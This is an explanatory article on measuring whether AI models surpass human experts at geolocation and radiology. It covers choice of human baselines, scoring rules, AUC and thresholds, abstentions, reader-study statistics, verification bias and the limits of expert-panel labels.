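# How to tell when AI models surpass human experts at perceptual tasks, and how to oversee them afterwards: evidence from geolocation and radiology

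## The two tasks and why they suit the question

Geolocation means working out where a photograph was taken from the image alone. In radiology, doctors examine X-rays and other scans for signs of disease. Both are perceptual tasks because most of the skill is in seeing and interpreting what an image contains. Both have human experts who far outperform ordinary people, and AI models now compete with those experts. The two tasks are therefore well suited to studying the more general question of how people could tell that a model has surpassed the best experts, and what changes once it has.

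A model that surpasses human experts is usually called "superhuman". Superhuman performance is measured performance above that of a named group of human experts, on a named task, under stated conditions. The measured performance of those experts is the human baseline. The term is only useful with these details, because a model may beat a strong amateur but lose to a champion, or beat the champion on a still picture but lose when the champion can walk down the road and read a sign.

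The overseer is the person or institution responsible for accepting, rejecting or limiting what the model does. While experts are better than the model at the task, the overseer can send a doubtful answer to an expert and go with the expert's opinion. Once the model is better, an expert's disagreement is much weaker evidence of a mistake, and an overseer who always defers to the expert will sometimes reject a correct answer.

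### Answers that do not depend on the experts

In many skilled trades, the experts are also the judges. If a panel of senior lawyers decides which legal briefs are good, the panel scores 100 per cent by definition, and a model loses marks wherever it is right and the panel is wrong. Such a test can show at most that the model agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

A street photograph with recorded coordinates avoids this difficulty, because researchers can use the coordinates to measure how far off both the expert and the model are. The reference standard is the source of the answer that counts as correct. In radiology the best one is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. Biopsies are a less complete standard than coordinates, because doctors rarely biopsy someone whose scan looked normal. Some studies use a panel of radiologists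 instead, which reintroduces the lawyers' problem.

Chess and mathematics also have outside answers, but in those fields a finished answer can often be checked by examining the answer itself. A reader can go through a proof line by line, whereas a pair of coordinates contains no steps to check. The examiner knows the true location during a test, but in ordinary use nobody does, because people ask only when they don't know the place. An overseer of a geolocation or radiology model is in the same position, with a record of past tests and a new answer that comes without proof.

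Researchers can still disagree about whether models beat experts even when the correct answers are known independently. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) reported that its model of the same name won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals at GeoGuessr, an online geolocation game. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the game's 2025 world champion, concluded from its own comparison that humans still lead, by a small margin that probably depends on the set-up.

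### Geolocation: how GeoGuessr works

Anton Wallén, a Swedish developer, built GeoGuessr in 2013 on Google Street View, Google's archive of 360-degree roadside photographs. The player sees a random panorama and guesses its location on a world map, using only what the scene contains (Euronews, 2025). A classic game has five rounds, each worth up to 5,000 points. In the Moving setting, players can travel along the road, pan and zoom. In No Move they can only pan and zoom, and in NMPZ ("no move, pan or zoom") they see a single still image.

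Serious players compete in duels. Both players see the same place, and whoever scores lower loses "health" equal to the difference, so in a round that ends 4,900 to 4,400 the loser's health drops by 500. GeoGuessr's 2026 league rules start both players on 5,000 health and allow 60 seconds a round, and 15 seconds once either player has guessed. Each round a player wins also adds 0.5 to the multiplier on the damage they do later. The world championship, first held in 2023, has also used one-minute rounds. The result of a duel therefore depends on the size and timing of each player's mistakes, and the winner may not be the player who guessed closer on average.

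Ranked players move up through divisions according to a rating, which GeoGuessr's guide says depends on their results and their opponents' strength. Bronze, Silver and Gold are the lower divisions, Master is above them, and Champion is at the top. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* puts a Master-level rating of 1,188 just short of the Champion Division. Haas and colleagues describe that division as the top 0.01 per cent of players, and they count 65 million players. If the percentage refers to all of them, about 6,500 people qualify, whereas 24 took part in the 2026 world championship. Evidence that a model is better than Champion players therefore does not establish that it is better than the world champion.

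Experts often use very small clues. Talreja and colleagues had three experts, the 2025 champion and two Champion Division players, explain in writing how they located 500 scenes, which produced 800 lists of evidence. The experts cited infrastructure most, especially utility poles and bollards (the short posts at the edge of a road). A short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap, for instance, suggests Austria or the former Yugoslavia. Vegetation and architecture came next, and the experts also cited soil and the shapes of licence plates. One expert, sure that a scene was in Argentina and probably in the Córdoba mountains, compared the angle of a ridge with that of the road and settled on a specific provincial route in San Luis.

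Another group of clues, which players call "meta", comes from how Google took the pictures, such as the camera quality, the visible parts of the Street View car, and which regions Google has covered at all. For example, the car that photographed Ghana had black tape on one end of its roof rack. Using the tape as a clue is fair, and it is good evidence in the game, but it doesn't help with a picture from somebody's phone. So a high GeoGuessr score, for a person or for a model that learned from the same imagery, may overstate how well either would locate photographs in general.

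### The GeoGuessr score

GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule. Players and researchers have worked it out from results, and Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, give it as

S(d) = 5000 · exp(−10d / D)

where d is the distance in kilometres from the guess to the true place and D is the size of the map, measured along the diagonal of the smallest latitude–longitude rectangle that contains it. For the world map D is about 14,917 km. Haas and colleagues recorded scores from the game and arrived at 5000 · exp(−d / 1492.7), which never differs from the other formula by as much as two points.

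A guess 0.5 km from the true location scores about 4,998 points. The score falls to 4,983 at 5 km, 4,373 at 200 km and 1,308 at 2,000 km, halving about every 1,034 km.

The scoring curve is nearly flat at the distances where most expert guesses fall. Cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres, often the difference between the right town and the right street, earns 15 points, while cutting one from 2,000 km to 200 km earns more than 3,000. Suppose one player makes four guesses that are 5 km out and one that is 2,000 km out, while another is 200 km out all five times. The first player totals about 21,240 points and the second about 21,860. But the first player's median distance error, the distance that half of the guesses fall within, is 5 km, and the second player's is 200 km. The two measures rank the players in opposite orders, and both are correct, because an occasional very large error lowers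 the total score substantially but has little effect on the median.

Scores also depend on the map. On a map where D is 1,000 km, a 200 km error earns only 677 points, so an average from a map of one country cannot be compared with an average from the world map. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page describes a test of AI models, run by a separate team on maps made by GeoGuessr players. The test awards the full 5,000 points for any guess within 25 metres or 0.001 per cent of the map's size, whichever is larger, which allows an error of roughly 150 metres on a map about 15,000 km across.

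### Radiology: reads, thresholds and AUC

A read is one reader's examination and judgement of one patient's images. In breast screening, the images are usually four X-rays (mammograms), two of each breast. The reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or clear her until the next screening round.

Screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms, nearly all of whom are healthy. Diagnosis starts from a reason for suspicion, such as a lump or an abnormal screening result, and aims to find out what is wrong and how far it has gone. The images may look alike, but a reader doing diagnosis expects cancer in one of every few cases, while a reader doing screening expects it in fewer than one in a hundred. These are different tasks, so a model that does well at one still needs to be tested on the other.

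Many European screening programmes use double reading: two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles disagreements. In the United States, a single radiologist usually decides. "Better than radiologists" could therefore mean better than the average reader, the best reader, or the pair with its tie-breaker, which is normally the hardest to beat. For now, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists.

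A model that reads mammograms typically gives each one a number for how suspicious it looks. The threshold is the number above which the programme recalls the woman. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears. Suppose that 1,000 women attend and 10 of them have cancer. (These figures are invented, and a real screening round usually finds somewhat fewer cancers.) The same model, reading the same images, might give these results at two thresholds:

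| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer: flagged | 7 | 9 |
| Women with cancer: missed | 3 | 1 |
| Healthy women: flagged | 30 | 99 |
| Healthy women: cleared | 960 | 891 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 97% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold finds two more cancers and recalls 69 more healthy women, but the model is no better at telling the two groups apart. Anyone who reports only sensitivity can therefore make a model look superhuman by lowering the threshold. Sensitivity would reach 100 per cent if a programme recalled every woman.

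AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without depending on a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged as the threshold moves across its full range. The area under it equals the probability that the reader or model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The 1,000 women form 9,900 such pairs (10 diseased times 990 healthy). In the same review, models reading alone had an average AUC of about 0.89, which would mean ordering roughly 8,800 of those pairs correctly, compared with about 4,950 for random guessing. The 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study should usually fall, runs from 0.73 to 0.96. Because this range is so wide, the review advises against applying the average to a new programme without a local test.

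A programme still has to choose a threshold, and two models with the same AUC can miss different numbers of cancers at that threshold.

The share of flagged women who have cancer also depends on the mix of cases. At the high threshold, 37 women are recalled and 7 of them have cancer, about one in five. If the same model screened 500 women with cancer and 500 without, at the same sensitivity and specificity, about 96 per cent of the women it flagged would have cancer. Researchers often build test sets with extra cancers because an ordinary sample contains so few. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, another systematic review, lists this practice among the main weaknesses of the evidence.

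### Specialised models and vision-language models

PIGEON is a specialised model, meaning one trained for a single perceptual task. Haas and colleagues began with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, and trained it further on Street View images with captions describing the region, the climate and which side of the road people drive on. They then divided the world into 2,203 cells and used four photographs from each of 100,000 GeoGuessr locations to train the model to predict which cell a scene belongs to. For a new scene, PIGEON assigns a probability to every cell, compares the scene with clusters of training images inside the five most likely cells, picks the best match, and outputs a latitude and longitude. A specialised mammography model is similarly narrow, and typically returns a suspicion score, perhaps with marks on the image.

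Vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general models that take images and text and answer in text. Testers can test them on geolocation without training them for it. According to Epoch AI, the GeoBench team uses a basic prompt that encourages the model to look for visual clues and then asks for coordinates and a country. Mao and colleagues gave 23 vision-language models tools for turning, zooming and moving through Street View. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and effort settings that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do, and poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak.

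Unlike PIGEON, vision-language models can also decline to answer, and they can write out a reasoning chain, a list of the evidence and steps that support an answer. This gives an overseer more information for judging an answer, provided that the written reasons are accurate, and they may not be even when the location is right. A vision-language model's success at locating photographs, however great, is not evidence that it can read mammograms, even though it will accept one and write a fluent report on it.

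### Two senses of "surpass"

A model can surpass experts by doing their own task more accurately, such as by placing more guesses in the right country or finding more cancers for the same number of recalls. It may do this only by having fewer lapses. For example, a player with ten seconds left might miss a bollard that the model notices, but would agree with the model at once on seeing the bollard again. Even less skilled people can check this kind of evidence. Talreja and colleagues point out that when a human explanation cites lane markings, a non-expert can confirm that they are there.

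The word can also mean drawing conclusions that no expert can draw from the same image, however long they look. A model would do this if it correctly predicted a cancer several years ahead from a mammogram that every radiologist would clear.

For geolocation, the *PIGEON* paper has only hints of this. It mapped which parts of a picture the model's answer depended on and found vegetation, road markings, utility posts and signs. Players' guides teach the same features, although nobody had trained the model on those guides. The paper suggested that the method could uncover strategies unknown to professionals, but it did not report one.

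They also had the model estimate things that are not part of the game. Its error on local temperature was about 1.3 °C, which may follow from knowing the place, since anybody who recognises Accra can look up its climate. It named the month of the photograph correctly 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for blind guessing if all months were equally common. This result is harder to explain by location alone. But the paper gives no human baseline for the month, so we can't tell whether experts would do worse.

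An overseer can check the first kind of superiority case by case, at least in principle, with an expert who knows where to look. Experts can't check the second kind by looking, so the overseer has to wait for the outcome or rely on how often the model has been right before. A model can have either kind without the other. For example, it could be less accurate than radiologists on average and still be right about a few cancers that none of them can see, and its average score would not show this.

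## Choosing the human comparison and the score

To test the claim that a model is "superhuman at geolocation", we need to know which people the model must beat, on which photographs, with what other information and tools, in how much time, and by what score. A testable version might be that model M gets a higher mean GeoGuessr score than the median of 20 Champion Division players on 200 Street View locations picked at random from the world map, where the model and the players see the same still image, the model has no internet access, and the players have 60 seconds per image. Critics may object to any of these conditions, but anyone can run the test, and it could show that the claim is false.

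Evaluators should decide all these details before seeing any results, because some combination of them will usually favour the model. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) write in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that medical researchers who choose a threshold after looking at the data tend to overestimate accuracy, especially when they have few patients.

### Time, inputs and tools

A time limit on the human experts can alone determine whether a model appears to surpass them. In the CAMELYON16 competition of 2015–16, algorithms and 12 pathologists examined 129 digitised tissue slides for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. According to *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, the human AUC was 0.810 with a time limit and 0.966 without one. The five best algorithms averaged 0.960, which is far above the pathologists'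 time-limited score but about equal to their score without a limit.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effect directly. People answered 960 questions about images, taken from ten existing tests of vision-language models, under four conditions. The image stayed up either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked, and the question came either before or after it. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then got the question were right 66.9 per cent of the time, against 81.0 per cent for people who got the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 models, 13 beat the lower human score and 6 beat the higher one.

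Even in the unhurried condition, people did not do as well as they can. V*, one of the ten tests, is about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95 per cent, but the people in Kang and colleagues' study scored only 60.6 per cent on two-option questions, where guessing would give 50. The most likely reason is that they saw the picture at a fixed size and could not zoom in.

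It is sometimes more useful to compare a model with experts who have better images. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* tested PANDA, a model that looks for pancreatic tumours on CT scans made without contrast dye, which is injected to make tumours easier to see. Thirty-three readers interpreted 291 of the same scans, and all 33 fell below the model's curve for finding lesions. In a second comparison, a pancreatic specialist had scans with contrast. This comparison bears on whether a hospital could do without contrast scans, whereas the first measures who reads non-contrast scans better.

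A model's lead over human experts can disappear when the experts work under their normal conditions. In PI-CAI, a study of prostate cancer on MRI, a model had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.86 for 62 radiologists who read 400 examinations for the study. The researchers also compared the model with readings that radiologists had made in routine practice on 1,000 examinations, when they had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reports that, at the same sensitivity of 96.1 per cent, specificity was 68.9 per cent for the model and 69.0 per cent for routine practice.

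In geolocation, humans and models often have different tools. Mao and colleagues used guesses from championship players who had one minute and a map to click on. The models had up to 40 steps to look around but had to state coordinates without a map. It is hard to say which side these differences favour.

### Which humans

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes drawing human baselines from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This sample is reasonable for comparing AI with people in general, but most adults have never learned to read a mammogram. A model could easily beat them at it and still read mammograms too poorly to be useful to a hospital.

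For expert tasks the usual baseline is the average practitioner, which suits a hospital that wants to know whether the model reads better than whoever is on duty. But individual practitioners can vary widely around that average. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, which covers breast tomosynthesis (a form of mammography that builds up a three-dimensional picture), the model's AUC of 0.840 was 0.007 above the average of 18 radiologists, but higher than the individual AUCs of only 10 of them. An average is even harder to interpret when it mixes levels of experience. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports them separately. On its difficult cases, qualified radiologists scored 83 per cent and trainees 45 per cent, so a model that scored 60 per cent would beat the trainee baseline but not the radiologist one.

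The median expert is a safer comparison than the average when a few readers are much worse than the rest, because those readers lower the average but hardly change the median. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) takes this approach, using the radiologist whose AUC ranked sixth out of 12 to represent the average radiologist.

To support a claim that a model surpasses the best experts, the tester should compare it with the best expert, chosen before the test on past results. If 18 equally good radiologists take a short test, one will come top by luck, and a model exactly as good as all of them will probably seem worse than "the best radiologist".

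A panel combines several experts' answers by vote or discussion. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would be right on 89.6 per cent of cases. Taking the best answer on each case would be right on 99.2 per cent, because it fails only when all three are wrong. A hospital can use a panel but can't pick the best answer on each case, because nobody knows which answer is right until the biopsy result arrives.

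The same thing happens with GeoGuessr scores. Take two equal players who each score 4,900 points in 80 per cent of rounds and 3,500 in the rest. Each averages

0.8 × 4,900 + 0.2 × 3,500 = 4,620.

If their bad rounds are independent, they both have one at the same time in only 4 per cent of rounds, so the better of the two guesses averages

0.96 × 4,900 + 0.04 × 3,500 = 4,844.

A model as good as either player would score 224 points a round below this baseline. The gap shrinks if the players tend to fail at the same places, and it grows to about 269 points if a third equally good player is added.

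Mao and colleagues use such a baseline, the better of two world championship finalists' guesses in each round, and acknowledge that it overstates how well one expert would do. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in experimental research, also uses the best of at least two experts' attempts at each task. Beating such a baseline is strong evidence that a model is superhuman, but a model that loses to it may still be better than every expert who took part. A tester who lets a model guess five times and keeps the closest guess gives the model the same advantage that these baselines give humans.

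### Median, mean and what counts as correct

Suppose a model is 30 km off on 60 per cent of photographs and 8,000 km off on the rest, while a human expert is always 150 km off.

| Score | Model | Expert | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance error | 30 km | 150 km | Model |
| Share of rounds with the closer guess | 60% | 40% | Model |
| Mean distance error | 3,218 km | 150 km | Expert |
| Mean GeoGuessr score | about 2,950 | about 4,522 | Expert |

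Here again, the model's worst misses don't affect the median, and its precision adds little to its mean GeoGuessr score. The model would almost certainly lose a duel, because two misses would eliminate it. Each miss would take away about 4,500 of its health points, while each good round would take away fewer than 400 of the expert's, before any multiplier.

The right score depends on the use. Someone with other evidence about a photograph can discard an absurd guess and would benefit from the model's precision, while someone who has to act on every guess would do better with the expert. Anyone claiming that a model surpasses experts should therefore name one main score in advance and also publish the full distribution of errors, so that readers with a different use can calculate the score that suits them.

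Researchers comparing models with radiologists must also choose what counts as a correct answer. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial model with 1,258 British mammogram readers on the images of 600 women. When a correct answer meant flagging the breast with the cancer, the model's AUC was 0.942 and the human average was 0.878. When it also meant marking the tumour, the model's AUC fell to 0.929 and the human average to 0.851. Under the looser rule, a reader can get credit for a cancer after marking a harmless spot elsewhere in the same breast.

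### When a model declines to answer

A tester can count an abstention as a wrong answer, leave it out, or report it separately. The choice can reverse a ranking. On one set of 80 locations in Mao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abstained 57 times. It averaged 4,324 points on the 23 locations it answered, slightly more than GPT-5.4, a later model that answered all 80 and averaged 4,221. If each abstention scores zero, GPT-5.2's average falls to 1,243.

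If abstentions are left out, a model is scored only on the places it answered, and those 23 were presumably the easier ones. But if abstentions count as zero, the score reflects how often the model guesses as well as its skill, because any guess in GeoGuessr earns more than zero.

Under a strict rule that Pavlou and colleagues call "intention to diagnose", medical researchers count an inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of heart-artery CT studies in which this rule gave an AUC of 0.93 and other ways of handling unreadable results gave 0.96 to 0.99.

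Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, applied the strict rule to GPT-5, which classified 300 masses in or near the ovary as benign or malignant. The model worked from experts' written descriptions, not the images, so this was not a perceptual test. With one prompt it gave 27 inconclusive answers and was right on 73.3 per cent of all cases. With a second prompt, which added a blood test result, it gave 13 inconclusive answers and was right on 74.7 per cent. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises these figures to 80.6 and 78.0 per cent, which reverses the ranking of the two prompts. The experts' own judgement was right on 87.3 per cent of cases, more than GPT-5 under either scoring method.

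Readers can make both calculations if the study reports enough detail. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes a six-cell table of positive, negative and inconclusive results for patients with and without the disease. Invalid results, such as those from a run that crashed, go in a separate table. Datta and colleagues avoided the problem of inconclusive results by forbidding the models to express uncertainty, which makes scoring simple but hides whether a model could have recognised the cases it would get wrong.

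### Reader studies

In a reader study, several radiologists and the model read the same set of cases. In the cleanest design, every reader sees every case, so nobody scores higher because they got easier ones. The result still depends partly on chance, because a different sample of patients or radiologists would have changed it.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, point out that researchers often allow for the first and forget the second. One of their examples is CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developers reported that it did significantly better than the average of four radiologists on a test with about 60 pneumonia cases. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's re-analysis estimated the radiologists' AUC at 0.73, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible values given the data) from 0.66 to 0.83. The model's AUC was 0.77, well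 inside that range.

The comparison is also difficult because radiologists and models produce different kinds of result. A radiologist who recalls some women and clears the others has one sensitivity and one specificity, which make a single point on a graph. Moving a model's threshold changes both values, so its results form a curve. If the radiologist's point lies below the curve, the model can be set to find more cancers with the same number of false positives, or the same number of cancers with fewer false positives. In PI-CAI, the model found 6.8 per cent more cancers than the radiologists at the same specificity, or gave 50.4 per cent fewer false positives at the same sensitivity. Both figures describe the same lead, but the second makes it seem much larger.

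*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared a model with radiologists on 249,402 screenings in Denmark. When the researchers set the model's threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, the model's specificity was slightly lower, at 97.5 per cent against 97.7. When they matched specificity instead, the model was comparable to the radiologists on every measure of accuracy.

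Averaging the radiologists' sensitivities and specificities understates their skill. For example, two equally skilled readers might differ only in caution, with one at 70 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity and the other at 90 per cent for both. Their average is 80 per cent sensitivity and 93.5 per cent specificity. But both readers are on the same ROC curve, and because ROC curves bulge upwards, a smooth curve through their two points has a sensitivity of about 84 per cent at that specificity. A model with exactly their skill would therefore appear about four percentage points more sensitive than the "average reader".

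Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend fitting a summary curve through all the readers' points instead. They did this for a well-known study by Esteva and colleagues, in which the average of 22 dermatologists fell below a skin-cancer model's curve. The summary curve reversed the result, with an AUC of 0.97 for the dermatologists and 0.94 for the model. The size of the reversal is uncertain, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the dermatologists' results off a published graph by eye, and the area under a summary curve includes thresholds that no dermatologist used. The bias itself doesn't depend on these estimates, because averaging points along a curve that bows upward gives a point below the curve. A review they cite found such averages in at least 70 per cent of papers comparing clinicians with AI.

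Readers who grade their suspicion on a scale have their own curve, but it is rough. The British readers in Taib and colleagues' study used five grades, which give at most four points between the ends of the curve. The researchers joined these points with straight lines, which miss some of the area under a curve that bulges above them. The model's 0-to-100 scale lost less area, so some of its lead in AUC may come from the difference in scales.

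Researchers can test for superiority or for non-inferiority. A model is superior if the whole confidence interval for its lead over the humans is above zero. It is non-inferior if the whole interval is above a small negative margin fixed in advance, so it may be slightly worse than the humans, but not by more than the margin. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) tested for non-inferiority first and then for superiority, with 68 radiologists, CT scans of 391 patients, and a margin of 0.05 in AUC. The model passed both tests, with an AUC of 0.92 against the radiologists' 0.88.

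That margin is larger than the lead the researchers later found, so a model could trail the human readers by as much as that lead and still count as non-inferior. In the tomosynthesis study, the model was also non-inferior to the average radiologist, and the interval for its lead ran from −0.048 to 0.062. The true difference could have been meaningful in either direction. An announcement that an AI "performs as well as radiologists" may be based only on a non-inferiority result like this one.

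### How many rounds a test needs

For a geolocation match, take the model's score minus the human's in each round. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, the 95 per cent interval for the average lead after n rounds is about 1.96 × s / √n either side of the measured lead. The interval excludes zero once

n > (1.96 × s / lead)².

With an assumed spread of 1,200 points and a lead of 225 points a round, n has to be about 110. OpenAI's o3 had a lead of about that size when it beat a Master-level player in April 2025, but the match lasted five rounds. With so few rounds, the interval extends more than 1,000 points on each side.

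The assumed spread is realistic, since Mao and colleagues' standard errors imply round-to-round spreads of about 830 to 1,600 points for their four highest-ranked models. The difference between two players' scores varies less if they find the same places hard. If each player has a spread of 1,200 and their scores are uncorrelated, the spread of the difference is about 1,700, and the test needs roughly 220 rounds. A correlation of 0.5 reduces that spread to 1,200, which is a good reason to give both players the same places.

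Even 110 rounds gives only about a 50 per cent chance of a clear result if the model's true lead is 225 points, because the measured lead will fall below that about half the time and the interval will then include zero. For an 80 per cent chance, the tester needs about 224 rounds. Smaller leads take many more rounds to detect, and a lead of 50 points needs about 2,200 for a 50 per cent chance. A thousand rounds against one Champion can show only that the model beats that Champion, so a claim about Champions in general needs a sample of them.

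In radiology, the precision of a sensitivity comparison depends on the number of cancers in the test, and adding healthy patients doesn't improve it. The study by Taib and colleagues included 318 breasts with cancer, far more than most studies. With the threshold set to match the humans' specificity, the model flagged 92.1 per cent of them and the average reader flagged 87.5 per cent. Even with that many cancers, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

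### What the guidance asks for

For comparisons with vision-language models, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they like. People and models should get the same items, answer options and scoring, because format can change the results considerably. Human accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points lower with the original two to five answer options than with just two. Where small details matter, people should be able to zoom, or the report should label their score as limited by the display. The report should also give the viewing time, the image size and resolution, the number of participants per item and how much they agreed.

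*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has requirements that carry over to perceptual tasks. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the participants' resources and any differences between the human test and the model's, and justify any use of different summary statistics for the two. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

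Published tests often fall well short of this. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering and found no human baseline in 52 of them. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports on their own models, all from the spring of 2025, against STREAM. All three contained several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. When a report leaves out the testing conditions, readers cannot tell whether a model that beat the published human score would also beat people who had more time or a larger screen. Missing details don't show that the human studies were careless, as Kang and colleagues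 say of the reports they audited.

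## Finding correct answers that the experts did not supply

A comparison between a model and experts needs correct answers as well as fair conditions, and some sources of answers cannot reveal a model that is right where the experts are wrong. From the most useful for this purpose to the least, the five common sources are:

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded coordinates | The exact error of every guess | A miss may mean only that the picture held too few clues |
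| Pathology | Whether the sampled tissue is cancerous | Doctors mostly biopsy people who already look suspicious |
| Follow-up over years | Cancers that every reader missed at the time | Results arrive late, and a new cancer can pass for a missed one |
| Expert panel | Whether a reader agrees with the panel | A reader who corrects the panel loses marks |
| Labels taken from reports | Whether a reader agrees with the radiologist who wrote the report | Labelling errors add to the radiologist's own |

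Coordinates come first because they exist for every photograph in the test, easy or hard. Medicine has nothing equivalent.

### Biopsies, follow-up and verification bias

Patients usually have a biopsy only if a radiologist suspects disease. This causes verification bias, because the patients with a confirmed answer are not a fair sample of all patients, and comparing AI with radiologists on them favours the radiologists who selected them.

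Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 have cancer. Radiologists flag 80 of the cancers. A model flags 90, of which the radiologists flagged 75 and missed 15. If only the women the radiologists flagged have biopsies, and researchers count everyone else as healthy, the researchers will record 80 cancers. The radiologists will appear to have found all 80 and the model 75, and the model's 15 extra cancers will count as false alarms.

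| Measured sensitivity | Radiologists | Model |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 cancers known | 80% | 90% |
| Biopsies only | 100% | 94% |
| Biopsies and follow-up | 87% | 91% |

The last row assumes that 12 of the 20 missed cancers are diagnosed over the next few years and that the model had flagged nine of them. With follow-up included, the model again outperforms the radiologists, although their sensitivity is still overestimated because eight cancers remain unknown. Researchers can also reduce the bias by offering further tests to people whom only the model flagged.

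Follow-up of this kind identifies interval cancers, which were an outcome in a large Swedish trial of AI-supported screening. Choosing how long to wait is difficult. A short follow-up misses slow-growing cancers, while a long one picks up cancers that did not exist at the time of imaging. By the end of a three-year follow-up, the developer may also have replaced the model.

### How a panel hides superhuman skill

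Researchers who have neither biopsies nor years of follow-up often ask several experts to agree on an answer. Suppose the question is yes or no and the panel is wrong on 8 per cent of cases. A model that is always right disagrees with the panel on exactly those cases, so it scores 92 per cent.

Now take a human reader who makes half of the panel's errors and is also wrong on 2 per cent of the cases that the panel gets right. Measured against the panel, the reader scores

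0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.5 ≈ 0.942,

or about 94 per cent. The test ranks a reader who is wrong on about 6 per cent of cases above a model that is never wrong.

More generally, let e be the panel's error rate, s the share of its errors that the reader also makes, and r the reader's error rate on the remaining cases. The reader outscores a perfect model whenever

e × s > (1 − e) × r.

With the figures above, the reader needs to share only 23 per cent of the panel's errors. Radiologists with similar training looking at the same image could plausibly share that many. A model trained on radiologists' labels may also learn their mistakes, and it could then outscore a model that corrects them. Adding more experts does not help if they all miss the same things, but the panel can be given later scans or biopsy results, so that its answer depends on more than the test image.

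Panel labels can still support a limited claim of superhuman performance. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive two limits from rates of agreement alone, without knowing any of the true answers. One is a ceiling on the true accuracy of the average annotator, meaning a person who labels the cases. Annotators who are usually right must usually agree, so frequent disagreement means that their average accuracy can't be very high. For K annotators the ceiling is

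U = √[ (1/K²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ P(annotators i and j agree) ],

where the sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. If three annotators agree with one another on 80 per cent of cases, U = √[(3 + 6 × 0.8) / 9], or about 93.1 per cent. The other limit is a floor: the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the panel. If the floor is above the ceiling, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

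The ceiling assumes that when one annotator is right, the others are no less likely to be right. The floor assumes that where the panel is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. On yes-or-no questions, the model must therefore be right on more than half of those the panel gets wrong. The reader in the example is right on exactly half, so their score against the panel equals their true accuracy. If a model has learned most of the panel's mistakes, the floor's assumption fails and the score overstates the model's accuracy.

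Xu and colleagues applied the method to two language tasks and found that some models were, with high probability, better than the average annotator. But if a model agreed with the panel of three on 95 per cent of cases, their formula would require about 12,000 cases to reach 95 per cent confidence, far more than most reader studies have. Even a perfect model would fail if it agreed with the panel on only 92 per cent of cases, because that is below the ceiling of 93.1 per cent. The method also cannot show that a model beats the panel, because it has no better answers to judge the panel by.

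### When the panel disagrees

A divided panel also makes it hard to tell good readers from bad ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, assume that if 60 per cent of experts choose the majority answer on a case, another expert has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. On 100 such cases, an expert's chance of matching the majority on 80 or more is about 1 in 60,000.

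They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine findings, using three other radiologists as the human baseline. When the five were unanimous, the other three matched the label 95 per cent of the time. When the five split three to two, the other three matched it 63 per cent of the time, close to the predicted 60 per cent.

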